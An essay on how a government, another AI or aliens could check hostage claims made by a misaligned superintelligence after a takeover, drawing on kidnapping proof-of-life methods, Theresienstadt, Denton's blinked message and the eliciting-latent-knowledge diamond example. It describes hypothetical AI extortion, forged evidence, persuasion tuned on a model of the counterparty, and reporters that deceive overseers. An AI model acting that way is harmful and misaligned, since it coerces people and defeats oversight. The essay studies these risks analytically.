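# Verifying whether hostages held by an opaque superintelligence exist and are being harmed

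## What a captor would have to prove

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that outperforms people at practically every mental task. Writers on AI safety call it misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and much of their work is about whether such a system would seize power and whether anyone would survive. A smaller body of work is about threats. An AI that had captured people, or copied their minds into its computers, might threaten to hurt them unless someone met its demands. Anyone who received that threat would have to decide how much of it to believe before deciding how to answer.

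The captor is the party that says it holds hostages, and the counterparty is the party it makes demands of. A hostage claim is the captor's statement that captives exist, that they are in a certain condition, and that the captor will harm or spare them depending on the counterparty's answer. An AI captor is likely to be opaque, meaning that outsiders cannot reliably read its reasoning and intentions from its code, weights (the numbers set during training) or behaviour. Human kidnappers also hide their intentions, but the police have a fair idea of what a kidnapper can fake.

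### Why an AI might keep people at all

An AI that had taken over and had no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them as a by-product of its industry. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) accepts this but argues that a very small reason to spare them could be enough. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and Greenblatt estimates that it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping them only as brain scans running on computers might take closer to a trillionth.

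An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. Greenblatt's candidates include aliens the AI meets later and, more speculatively, distant parties it can't communicate with but whose choices it can predict. An AI might even let everyone die and store the scans in case a buyer turned up. Trade could also lead to harm, though Greenblatt mentions this only briefly: an AI might harm people to threaten someone who cares about them, or carry out such a threat for another system in exchange for something. He thinks active motives to kill or harm people are unlikely overall, and it is unclear to him why anyone would bother with such a powerless group.

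Others doubt that people would be spared at all. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would have to care about people in precisely the right way before it gave them anything, and that this is unlikely. This is a serious objection to hopes of mercy but a weaker one to hostage-taking, since a captor only has to expect that someone else cares about its captives. A reader's reply to Greenblatt raises a harder problem for hostage-taking. A billionth of everything within reach may still be a whole galaxy, and an AI with a use for galaxies will not give one up for a slight preference. Captives would therefore have to bring the AI something in return, which they can do only if some counterparty values them and believes that they exist.

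That counterparty could be a surviving government, another AI or an alien civilization. Greenblatt uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs hold effectively all power. A government would then have nothing left to surrender, so it could be the counterparty only if the AI's control were partial. Such a government would at least have its citizens' records and access to their relatives, and it could think of questions to ask. Another AI might be as skilled as the captor and detect forgeries that would fool any human investigator, but whether it cared about human captives would depend on its goals. An alien civilization would be in the worst position to judge, because it might know humans only from what the captor chose to preserve. It could hardly tell a contented person from one whose brain the captor had altered to seem contented.

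The literature on threats rarely deals with verification directly. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, is typical. In its opening example, Alice has a button that would destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. The essay considers whether Alice would really press the button, how well she and Bob can predict each other, and whether a victim could pretend to comply, but it assumes that the button exists and does what Alice says. Its hostage example likewise begins after terrorists have captured an American journalist. To learn how to verify whether a hostage exists, one has to look at cases where people faced a similar problem, such as ransom kidnappings, staged inspections, data extortion and cryptographic proofs.

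### Four claims in one

In February 2026 the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie made a video addressed to whoever might be holding her mother Nancy, aged 84, who had disappeared from her home in Arizona. The family needed to know "that she is alive and that you have her", Michigan Public (2026) reported. The second fact needed its own proof, because within days law enforcement had received several ransom notes from people who claimed to have her, according to another Michigan Public (2026) report. If five unconnected senders each claim to hold the same woman, at most one is telling the truth, and a family with no other evidence has no reason to give any of them more than a one-in-five chance.

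An AI's hostage claim divides further, into four parts:

1. Existence: the captor holds captives.
2. Identity: they are the people, or the kind of beings, that the captor says they are.
3. Condition: the captor is harming them, or sparing them, now.
4. Dependence: what the captor does to them next depends on the counterparty's answer.

Good evidence for one part of the captor's claim may be worthless for another. A picture of a recognizable face can help identify a captive, but it may be years old. A live conversation is evidence of a captive's condition, but it can be out of date within the hour. To establish dependence, the captor must convince the counterparty both that refusal would bring harm and that agreement would prevent it. Even a thorough inspection of the captives could not establish this, because it concerns the captor's future conduct.

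A captor would have to prove both that it would hurt the hostages if refused and that it would not if obeyed, and either proof can fail. In another scenario from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an AI tells an engineer called Bob to connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him after its takeover if he refuses. The essay points out that the AI would no longer have a reason to hurt Bob once it had taken over. It also observes that a threatener can show commitment by carrying out part of a threat. But hurting hostages before getting an answer is poor evidence that the harm depends on the answer. It shows that the captor is willing to hurt them, but also gives some reason to suspect that it would do so whatever the answer was.

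Doubts about the parts of the captor's claim compound. A counterparty that is 80% confident of existence, and 80% confident of each of the three later parts given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident of the whole claim (0.8⁴). That probability alone doesn't determine how much the counterparty should concede.

### Bodies, emulations and invented people

What would count as evidence depends heavily on what sort of captive the captor says it has.

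Living people take up space and need food and air. They existed before the captor took them, so investigators can check their identities using medical records, fingerprints and relatives. The captor cannot duplicate them at will, and each release leaves it with one fewer hostage.

An emulation simulates a particular person's brain in enough detail to produce the same mental processes. Relatives could question an emulation about shared memories, much as they could question the person. But the captor could store a brain scan for centuries without running it, and no one would be experiencing anything. The captor could run the emulation only while the counterparty was speaking to it, so that the hostage claim was true only during the check. The captor could also copy the file, so it would lose nothing by handing over one copy. It might keep one copy in comfort and another in pain, and an honest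 report on the first wouldn't show how the second was being treated.

The captor might also create simulated people who never lived anywhere else. No one would have reported them missing, and they would have no earlier life to check their answers against. Only the captor's computing power would limit their number. For these captives, the identity question becomes whether they are anyone at all, since a program that describes pain convincingly may not feel any. Philosophers disagree over whether simulations, including emulations, can suffer.

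Counterparties may not care equally about all kinds of hostages. The essay *ASI Already Knows About Torture* imagines someone telling the President of the United States that an astronomical number of simulated beings will suffer unless he complies. It predicts that the president would think the speaker crazy and go back to work, but that an identifiable American victim would get his attention. The essay presents this as common sense, without evidence, and it is a guess about only one sort of counterparty. Another AI, or an alien civilization that had long lived alongside digital minds, might see no moral difference between an American citizen and a simulated person. The guess seems right for present-day governments, though, so the captives a captor could most easily create are the ones a human government would be least likely to make concessions for.

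### Talk, signals and disclosure

Economists sort messages by what it would cost to send them falsely. Someone selling a used car illustrates the main possibilities.

A captor's bare statement that it holds ten thousand people should do little to convince anyone. Such a statement is cheap talk, a message that is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true. Cheap talk can still inform when both sides want the same outcome, but a captor wants the ransom whether or not the hostages exist, just as someone selling a used car wants the money whether or not it runs well.

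A car seller who offers to pay for any repairs in the first year is sending a costly signal, an action that would cost a liar more than a truthful sender, because a seller with a bad car can expect large bills. The difference in cost has to depend on whether the claim is true. A captor that destroyed something valuable in front of its counterparty would prove that it was rich, or perhaps determined, but it would lose just as much if it had no captives. The seller's guarantee also relies on courts to enforce it. A captor could promise to forfeit something if its claim turned out to be false, but it is hard to see who would collect from a superintelligence.

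Finally, the seller lets the buyer's own mechanic examine the engine. This is verifiable disclosure, which means evidence that the sender can show or withhold but cannot forge. A buyer can learn something even from a refusal, since a seller with a sound engine has little reason to keep the mechanic out. Refusal is weaker evidence in a hostage case, because even a truthful captor has good reason to turn away inspectors, who might find out where the captives are and come back to rescue them.

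Whether evidence counts as disclosure depends on what the sender can forge, which changes over time. A grainy photograph of a captive once came close to disclosure, but even video is now nearly cheap talk. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Guthrie case Heith Janke, the head of the FBI's Phoenix office, said investigators could no longer trust a video as proof of life because of advances in AI.

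### How far evidence should move a belief

This slippage can be put in numbers. A credence is the probability that a party assigns to a claim. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, is simplest when written in odds, that is, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it:

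odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a government has 20% credence that the captor holds anyone. Its odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or one to four. It then receives a video of captives and estimates that a captor with captives would certainly send such a video, while a captor without any would have a 5% chance of producing one as good. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, which is 20. Multiplying the original odds by 20 gives five to one, or a credence of about 83%.

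If the captor could produce the same video without captives and would certainly do so, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 20%, or odds of one to four, however harrowing the video was. If the chance of a successful forgery were one half, the ratio would be 2 and the credence would rise only to 33%.

A second video may not help. If the 5% is the chance that this captor can forge videos at all, then a captor that can forge one can forge a thousand, and the ratio for the whole collection is still 20. A government that multiplied by another 20 for the second video would reach an unjustified credence of 99%. The same video may also have different ratios for different parts of the claim, such as 20 for existence and 1 for dependence.

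A captor's ability to forge evidence affects the bottom half of the ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes swindlers who have kidnapped no one but alter photographs from social media to show a supposed victim. On close inspection, the pictures often contain mistakes, such as a missing tattoo or scar or the wrong bodily proportions, and some swindlers send them as messages that soon vanish so that relatives have little time to look. As long as most forgers make such mistakes, a picture without any is some evidence of a real kidnapping. As forgers improve, the ratio gets closer to 1, and for a superintelligence it would be almost 1.

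If a superintelligence can predict human reactions as well as *Factors of extortion scenarios* supposes, it can also test many messages on its model of the counterparty and send whichever one persuades. The counterparty should then expect to feel persuaded whether or not there are captives, so its conviction is poor evidence that they exist. This handicaps a truthful captor, because a lying captor of equal ability would show nearly all of the same things.

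Some evidence is impossible to produce, even with unlimited skill, without the captives or something taken from them. The FBI advises families to agree on a code word that only they know. An ordinary swindler cannot guess it, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the caller holds the person. If a superintelligence gave the right word, that would be good evidence that it had somehow got access to the person's memory, but it may have questioned a living prisoner, read a scan of someone who died years ago, or simply listened in when the family chose the word.

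## Ransom kidnapping and proof of life

Families and police have long dealt with ransom callers who may not hold anyone. Before discussing money, they ask for proof of life, evidence that the captive is alive and held by the person making the demand. Their methods are simple, and most rely on limits that human kidnappers have and a superintelligence might not.

### How negotiators test a caller

Until recently, a photograph or phone call was usually enough to show that a captive was alive. Joseph Lestrange, who worked in law enforcement for 32 years, describes both in Michigan Public's *How the use of AI and 'deepfakes' plays a role* (2026). The captive posed with that day's newspaper or spoke to someone on the phone. The kidnapper can't have taken the photograph before the newspaper came out, but may have killed the captive an hour after taking it. A call better establishes when the captive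 was alive, provided that the captive responds to what the relatives say. Otherwise the kidnapper might be playing a recording.

Negotiators can also send a question that only the captive can answer. The relatives choose something that no document records and no stranger could guess, such as what two sisters once buried in the garden. A kidnapper who holds the captive can get the answer by asking. The test works even through typed notes because it doesn't require seeing the captive's face or hearing their voice. A correct answer to a new question is evidence that the captive exists, is the right person, and was alive and able to talk when the question arrived. It reveals little about how the kidnapper is treating the captive and nothing about what will happen after payment.

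A caller's failure to answer a proof-of-life question is also evidence. Suppose four out of five kidnappers with a living captive would answer, while the fifth would refuse for fear that the police might trace the exchange. A caller without a living captive can't answer. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 to 1, so a family that began at even odds that the caller has a living captive should drop to one to five, or a credence of about 17%. Silence counts only against the claim that the caller has a *living* captive, since a kidnapper whose captive has died will be silent too.

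### Insurers and crisis responders

Companies that send staff to dangerous places can buy insurance that provides expert help if they are kidnapped. In *Kidnap*, a study of the ransom business, the political economist Anja Shortland describes around 20 underwriters at Lloyd's of London who dominate the world market. When someone kidnaps an insured person, the insurer sends an experienced consultant called a crisis responder. In *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016), Shortland writes that the responder's tasks include finding out whether the person demanding the ransom has a live hostage. Responders also advise on the negotiation, prepare families for threats of violence and manage the delivery of the money.

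By Shortland's figures, 97.5% of insured kidnapping victims come home alive. The New York Review of Books puts the proportion for kidnappings in general at around 90%. Proof of life should not get all the credit for the difference, because insured clients also get security advice and professional help with the exchange. The insured figure also leaves out most of the hardest cases, because the law keeps insurers from organizing the response when terrorists make demands of governments. Both percentages cover only real kidnappings, so neither measures how often responders catch a caller who is bluffing.

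Many gangs kidnap repeatedly, so insurers pool what they learn and come to know how each group behaves, as Shortland explained to Marketplace (2019). Much of the insurers' success comes from these repeated dealings. Nobody will negotiate with a kidnapper known for killing hostages after payment. The ransom trade relies on a record of kept bargains to establish that a hostage's fate depends on payment, which proof of life can't do. A superintelligence making its first and perhaps only demand would have no such record for its counterparty to consult.

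### A child the rebels had lost

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a rebel group, had plenty of experience holding hostages. In 1994 it kidnapped a scientist, Thomas Hargrove, and released him eleven months later, after his family had made two payments. The Colombian government counted about 750 FARC captives at the end of 2007. According to ARSOF History, a proof-of-life video of some of the group's American captives came out that November. Yet a few weeks later FARC promised to free a child it did not have.

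The boy's mother was Clara Rojas, a lawyer whom the FARC had kidnapped in February 2002 along with the presidential candidate Ingrid Betancourt. She gave birth in a jungle camp in April 2004 and named her son Emmanuel. In December 2007 the rebels announced that they would release Rojas, Emmanuel and a former congresswoman, Consuelo González, to Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez. Chávez assembled a team of international observers and called the mission Operation Emmanuel. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the rebels never told him where to collect the hostages, and on New Year's Eve they called off the handover, blaming Colombian army operations. Colombia's president, Álvaro Uribe, said the same day that the real reason was probably that the FARC didn't have the boy.

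According to an Associated Press account in the Sun Journal, the rebels took the baby from Rojas in January 2005 and left him with a peasant, José Crisanto Gómez. That June Gómez took him to a hospital, calling him a nephew named Juan David. Doctors found malnutrition, a jungle parasite and a broken arm that had not healed properly. They suspected abuse, and the state welfare agency took custody of the child and later placed him with foster parents in Bogotá, without knowing who he was. The FARC doesn't seem to have known about any of this. Gómez told investigators that rebels came looking for him after announcing the release, believing he still had the boy. They gave him until 30 December to produce the child and threatened to kill him if he failed, according to the Colombian government, as reported by MercoPress (2008).

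A police officer who escaped from the FARC in early 2007 had told the authorities that the rebels broke Emmanuel's arm during his delivery. This injury led investigators to connect him with the child in the welfare system. They compared the boy's mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, with that of Rojas's mother and brother, and it matched. Such a match shows that a child belongs to a maternal family, but not which woman in it gave birth to him. *Cablegate* (2008), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Bogota to Washington, records that the chief prosecutor spoke of "high probability" when announcing the result on 4 January and had sent the evidence to Spain for independent verification. Venezuela's foreign minister still cast doubt on the boy's identity because Colombia would not hand over the DNA evidence. Fox News reported that Rojas's brother told reporters only her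 release would settle the matter, since laboratories could then compare mother and son directly.

Late that day the FARC admitted it didn't have Emmanuel. It said it had placed him with a family in Bogotá for his safety, and it accused Uribe of kidnapping him, according to Christian Today's *Colombian rebels admit not having boy hostage*. The FARC freed the two women on 10 January, and Rojas saw her son three days later.

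Historians may never know whether the promise was a trick or a mistake, but the hunt for Gómez suggests a mistake. If so, even a perfect lie detector would have cleared the FARC's negotiators, because they believed what they were saying. A superintelligence is less likely to lose track of a captive, but a counterparty that was somehow sure of a captor's honesty would still have to ask whether the captor had checked its claims.

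Apart from the rebels' failure to turn up, all the evidence that exposed the false promise came from people and records outside their control: a hospital file, a welfare agency, an escaped prisoner and two relatives willing to give blood. The DNA test could settle the question because Emmanuel had only one body, so he could not be in both Bogotá and the jungle. If a captor claims to hold an emulation of someone, finding that person safe at home doesn't refute the claim.

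### What AI forgery changed

In May a caller told Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, that a drug cartel had her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico before she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, also reports that one security firm made a voice clone with an 85% match to the speaker from three seconds of recorded speech. Live conversations can be faked too. In Hong Kong in 2024, fraudsters held a video call with a finance worker in which every other participant was fake. The worker had suspected fraud but recognized colleagues' faces and voices, and paid out about $25.6 million.

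In its December 2025 notice on altered proof-of-life media, the FBI gives advice about code words and missing scars, and also tells families to keep a copy of any picture and to try to reach the supposed victim before paying. The Colombian government in effect tried to reach the victim. This is better advice than examining the picture, because it doesn't depend on spotting a forgery. Forensic laboratories can still examine a file's pixels and location data with tools that Lestrange calls very effective, but this takes time that a kidnapper's deadline may not allow. The FBI also warns that people who post about a missing relative may attract false claims.

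The family of Nancy Guthrie faced that situation in February 2026. A Tucson television station received a note dated the day after she disappeared. Its writer claimed to have her and demanded $4 million in bitcoin. One letter to the media mentioned an Apple Watch and a smashed floodlight. Heith Janke of the FBI told reporters that the public could have known those details (ABC News, 2026) and that the notes contained no proof of life (The Signal, *FBI*, 2026). Shortly after the family publicly asked for proof, a man in California messaged them about a bitcoin transfer. He later pleaded guilty to harassment and admitted he had known about an earlier ransom demand (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *California Man Pleads Guilty to Harassment in Connection with Ransom Demand*, 2026).

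*Savannah Guthrie's demand for mom's 'proof of life' is complicated* (Ortutay and White, 2026) reports that when Janke said investigators could no longer trust a video, the police had not said they had any deepfakes of Guthrie's mother. The possibility of forgery already meant that a genuine kidnapper could no longer use a video as proof of life. Details that only the kidnapper and the police know can partly replace video, but they easily become public, and then any impostor can quote them. A source told CNN that investigators had hoped to keep confidential that a masked person had come to the house on more than one night, until the FBI's director released an image that revealed it.

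A second note to the television station, dated 6 February, claimed that she had died. The FBI is treating the disappearance as a kidnapping for ransom. On 1 July it said that some of the notes were extortion attempts without legitimacy and that it was still investigating others, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Here are the key developments 6 months into the search* (2026). At the end of July investigators published the two notes, hoping someone would recognize the writer's phrasing. They judged another ransom message, in September, not credible, and had named no main suspect by the start of November, according to CP24's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026). On 28 November she had been missing for 300 days, and the authorities were no closer to an answer, according to Wong's *Nancy Guthrie* (2026). A $1 million reward is still on offer.

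### When the captor can read the captive's mind

A challenge question works if the captive and the counterparty share a secret that the captor can neither guess nor extract in advance. It is possible to say how much depends on the second condition. Let *g* be the chance of guessing one answer, *n* the number of questions, and *q* the chance that the captor got hold of all the answers in some way that doesn't need a living captive, such as a diary or an old interrogation. If a captor with a living captive always answers correctly, the likelihood ratio of a perfect score is

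1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *gⁿ*)

If the captor has a one-in-fifty chance of guessing each answer and there is a 1% chance that the diary has leaked, one correct answer gives a likelihood ratio of about 34, and three give a ratio of almost 100. Further questions can't raise it above 100, because a captor that has the diary can answer them all. If the chance of a leak is 90%, the ratio stays at about 1.1 however many questions are asked.

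*q* is low for human kidnappers because they don't know which of a captive's memories the family will ask about, they can't listen to a whole life story, and the captive may lie. A superintelligence could question a prisoner for years on every subject, or scan the prisoner's brain and look up the answers. It could then kill the prisoner and go on answering. The family and the prisoner might have agreed on a second code word as a warning, but a captor that can read brains would find that too.

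As with the code word, correct answers would still show that the captor probably had access to the person's memory at some time, rather than inventing its hostages from public records. They would be strong evidence that the captor *once had* the person, but almost no evidence that the person is alive now (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Asking about this morning's news wouldn't help, since a good enough model of the person would react to it as the person would.

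Aliens who had never met a human couldn't do even that much, because they wouldn't know the right answer to any question. They could interview captives separately and look for contradictions, which would catch a careless liar. They might also have picked up old radio and television broadcasts from Earth, which the captor couldn't have altered because nothing it sent could overtake them. But the captor would presumably know what people had broadcast and could invent humans to match. The broadcasts would still show that there had once been people to capture, which should make the aliens slightly more confident that the hostages exist before they looked at anything the captor sent.

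### Drawing names from an old register

If a captor claims to hold a great many people, the counterparty can also test the claim by random sampling. Suppose the captor claims to hold the entire population of a region, and a surviving government has an old paper population register, locked away where the captor couldn't have edited it. The government picks 20 names at random and demands proof of life for each. A captor that holds everyone can comply, but one that holds only 80% of them has about a 1.2% chance (0.8²⁰) of having all 20. Proof for all 20 therefore favours "all of them" over "80% of them" by a ratio of about 87. These figures are practically the same for a population of fifty thousand or fifty million.

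Small gaps are much harder to find. A captor that holds 99% of the hostages it claims would pass the same test 82% of the time. The government would have to draw about 300 names to bring the captor's chance of passing below 5%.

The draw also has to come after the captor has made its claim, use a method the captor can't predict, and set a deadline too short for the captor to go and find people it doesn't hold, as the FARC tried to do with Emmanuel. If the register is old, some of the people in it will have died before the captor took anyone, and the captor can use this as an excuse for not producing someone. If the government accepts up to two such excuses without checking them, the 80% captor's chance of passing rises from 1.2% to about 21%.

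This assumes that the captor can't forge proof for someone it doesn't hold. If each forgery had an independent one-in-two chance of success, a captor holding 80% of the people it claims to hold would pass about 12% of the time. A superintelligence's forgeries are more likely to succeed or fail together. If the government thinks there is an even chance that the captor can forge proof for anyone, it should put the same captor's chance of passing at about 51%. A captor with no hostages would have roughly the same chance. Random sampling therefore helps only if the captor can't easily fake the test used for each name.

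### Releasing a captive for examination

The strongest test a counterparty could apply to a name from the register is to have the captor hand that person over. Doctors could then compare the person's DNA with that of relatives and look for old fractures and dental work, using their own instruments and without a deadline. A freed captive can also testify about the others, as the escaped police officer did about Emmanuel.

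Releasing a hostage without payment also suggests that the captor holds more, because giving up its only hostage would leave it with nothing to bargain with, while a captor with ten thousand would lose little. The release doesn't suggest how many more, since a captor with two could profit from releasing one if that convinced the counterparty that it held thousands. The counterparty should insist on choosing the person by lot, because otherwise the captor can send the one it has treated best. Inspections arranged by a captor have the same weakness.

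Releasing a hostage proves that the captor held that person until then. For evidence about any other hostages, the counterparty depends on the released person's testimony, and prisoners know only what their captor let them see. A superintelligence that could edit memories might send back someone who sincerely remembered ten thousand fellow prisoners who had never existed. It might also grow a body from a DNA sample and give it memories from a scan. Examiners would have no obvious way to tell. But a captor that could do this could also create as many new captives as it liked, so a counterparty that cared about anyone who suffers would have reason to worry either way.

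A captor that releases an emulation can keep a copy of the file, so the release doesn't show that it is willing to give up a hostage. The counterparty could run the file and question the person in it, but would risk running software written by a hostile superintelligence. Aliens who received a living human could establish that it was a living organism, but they would have no relatives to compare it with and no healthy human from which to learn what a well-treated one looks like.

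## Staged evidence: the Theresienstadt visit and the vault with doctored cameras

A captor that won't hand over any hostages may instead offer a tour of the place where it holds them. The SS gave such a tour on 23 June 1944 at Theresienstadt (Terezín in Czech), a ghetto and concentration camp 30 miles north of Prague. More than 150,000 Jews passed through the camp during the war and around 33,000 people died there, according to the Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's *23 June 1944*.

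### Eight hours in Theresienstadt

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners in wartime, had been asking to enter Theresienstadt since September 1942. It had begun sending parcels there and wanted to know whether they reached the right people. The Germans refused until June 1943, when they saw a chance to rebut reports that they were murdering Jews. That October they deported 466 Danish Jews to Theresienstadt, and Denmark's leaders insisted on a visit. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Theresienstadt* explains that Germany took this demand seriously because its army wanted to avoid unrest in Denmark and it hoped to keep importing ball bearings from Sweden.

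The authorities still postponed the visit five times, and used the delay to have prisoners rebuild the town. *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, on holocaust.cz, describes how the prisoners mended roads, planted roses in a square that Jews had not previously been allowed to enter, and fitted out shops, cafés and a playground. Indoors, they mainly improved the ground-floor rooms that the visitors would walk past. The town had a bank that issued worthless notes and a school that had never held a lesson. To make the place look less crowded, the SS deported 7,503 people to Auschwitz between 16 and 18 May. On the day of the visit, it kept war veterans and disabled people off the streets.

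Two Danish officials and an ICRC delegate, Maurice Rossel, toured Theresienstadt for eight hours. The SS had arranged for them to come upon a trial for theft, a football match with a cheering crowd and a children's opera. Paul Eppstein, the head of the prisoners' council, had a bruise under one eye. He had to play the town's mayor and gave the visitors false figures on deaths and food rations.

In *What did he really see?*, published on the ICRC's blog, the historian Daniel Palmieri (2026) used the organization's archives to reconstruct Rossel's part in the visit. Rossel was a doctor with three months' experience as a delegate. Nazi officials stayed with him throughout, and by Palmieri's account he could speak to only one prisoner, Eppstein. According to holocaust.cz, the delegates could also talk to the Danish prisoners, but a prisoner who complained would still have been in SS custody that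 evening. The ICRC normally insisted on private interviews because camps always knew when a delegate was coming and had time to clean up.

In his report, Rossel assessed housing, medical care and food under the headings he had learned to use for prisoner-of-war camps, and found conditions acceptable. He also called Theresienstadt a "final camp", meaning that the Germans did not normally send anyone elsewhere from it. He could not have observed this on a one-day visit, so his hosts presumably told him. The Germans had sent 7,503 people to Auschwitz five weeks before the visit, and they sent more than 18,000 others that autumn.

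The tour provided almost no evidence of how the prisoners lived. A decently run town would have looked pleasant, but so would a camp whose guards had spent six months decorating it, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The restrictions on the visit were better evidence. If private interviews would be forbidden at one in five camps with nothing to hide and nine in ten with something to hide, the ban should multiply the odds of concealment by 4.5. Rossel could also have asked to see twenty prisoners by name, since the ICRC had been sending parcels and presumably had names. The SS would then have had to produce them or explain where they were.

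Historians disagree about whether Rossel was fooled. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum thinks the inspectors were, partly because they expected to find people starving in the streets, as in the ghettos of occupied Poland, and found none. Palmieri concludes from the same contrast that Rossel was not fooled. Rossel knew how short of food Germany was, and noticed that Theresienstadt had supplies that people couldn't get in Prague. He repeatedly expresses astonishment in his report, and he told his hosts, sarcastically, that he couldn't see why they had put up so many obstacles. In one of the 38 photographs he took, he poses before a bandstand while many in the audience look towards the camera instead of the orchestra. Palmieri wonders whether they were trying to show that the concert was a farce.

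The photograph is weak evidence, since people look at cameras for many reasons. When the film-maker Claude Lanzmann challenged Rossel in 1979, Rossel refused to retract what he had written, which would be odd if he had been hinting at a fraud. Even if Palmieri is right that Rossel recognized the staging, an observer who knows that a scene is staged still doesn't know what is being hidden.

The ICRC seems to have put little trust in the tour. The German Red Cross had wanted the ICRC to send Carl-Jakob Burckhardt, one of its most respected members, whose approval would have been a propaganda victory. The ICRC sent Rossel, a junior delegate, instead, and Palmieri thinks it did so knowing that it could later blame his inexperience. In September 1944 it declined to publish his impressions, partly because it feared Germany would use them as propaganda, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's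 *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt*. It left the visit out of its 1946 report on the concentration camps and kept silent about it for decades. When Lanzmann's film came out in 1997, the ICRC agreed with him that Rossel should have seen through the deception and denounced it. Palmieri calls Rossel a scapegoat and treats the visit as part of the ICRC's own failure to protect the Jews.

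### A prisoner who blinked

North Vietnam captured Jeremiah Denton, a US Navy pilot, in July 1965. In May 1966 his captors had him interviewed by a Japanese television reporter. He looked thin and haggard but said he got adequate food, clothing and medical care. As he talked, he blinked the word "torture" in Morse code, which looked like a reaction to the film lights, according to The Week's *Jeremiah Denton Jr., 1924–2014*. The tape reached Japan with only minor cuts, and an American network bought and broadcast it. US Naval Intelligence decoded the message, which the National Archives' *Scenes From Hell* describes as the first clear confirmation that North Vietnam was torturing American prisoners. Denton later guessed that his captors didn't find out about the message until 1974.

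Morse code spells "torture" with fifteen dots and dashes. If Denton's blinks had been long or short at random, a given run of fifteen would have matched that sequence about once in 33,000 times (2¹⁵ = 32,768), and he repeated the word. An analyst who would have been equally struck by any of a hundred other words should divide this figure by 100, which still leaves a likelihood ratio in the hundreds. The spoken answer had a likelihood ratio of about 1, because a prisoner would have had to say the same thing whether or not it was true.

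Denton's captors could also force him to say what they wanted. In *When Hell Was In Session*, Denton (2013) recalls that in December 1968 guards tied him in a stress position for about twelve hours, until he agreed to write an apology to Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president. Weeks later they tortured him into reading the news aloud for the camp radio. The blinks were better evidence than the apology because his captors had missed them and would never have wanted anyone to receive that message.

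Neither condition is likely to hold for a superintelligence making threats. It is unlikely to miss a code that naval analysts could read, so if one of its videos contained a secret message, it probably chose to leave it in. The SS and the North Vietnamese were hiding cruelty, whereas a captor demanding concessions may want its counterparty to believe in cruelty that isn't happening. In that case, a hostage blinking "torture" would support the captor's demand, and the counterparty should suspect the message as Rossel should have suspected the rose bushes. A hostage blinking "nobody else here" would be far more persuasive, because the captor would have had a strong reason to cut it.

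### The diamond in the vault

Rossel at least dealt with people, whose abilities he roughly understood. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes an observer whose view depends on a machine they can't follow. In its example, a diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery. An AI operates the machinery, and the owners see the room only through a camera.

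One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would record next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor and selects the one whose predicted video people would rate most highly. Some sequences stop the thief. Others let the thief take the diamond but produce equally good video, by leaving a fake on the pedestal or interfering with the camera. The search compares only the predicted videos, so it does not favor sequences that stop the thief, and the sequences are too complicated for the owners to tell which kind it selected.

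Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras, perhaps watching one another, is a sensible remedy for doctored footage, but they don't want to rely on it. It may fail against a sufficiently capable AI, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors for as long as the AI kept finding plans that defeat them.

The owners might instead learn the truth from the predictor. To predict that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so its calculations must contain information about what really happened. The owners could train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions from those calculations. They could then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal without needing to understand how it might have been removed.

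But this training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator looks up where the diamond is in the predictor's model of the world and reports it. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is still there.

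People can grade the reporter's answers only in cases they understand, where the truth and what a person would conclude are the same. A truthful reporter and a human simulator therefore both get every question right. After ten thousand correct answers, the likelihood ratio between them is still 1, so the owners know no more about which one they have than when they started. If the graders sometimes make mistakes, the evidence favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and scores higher.

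Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this worry into a theorem. They separate two properties that people often run together. An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it is the system's own best guess, which means that for every alternative *ŷ*

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*)

where *Y* is the thing in question, *y* the answer given, *o* whatever the system observes, and Pr the probability according to the system's own model of the world. In suitable conditions, the two coincide for a capable enough system with enough information. This partly answers the worry that the FARC case raised about sincere captors that are mistaken: a superintelligence that honestly reported on its captives would probably be right.

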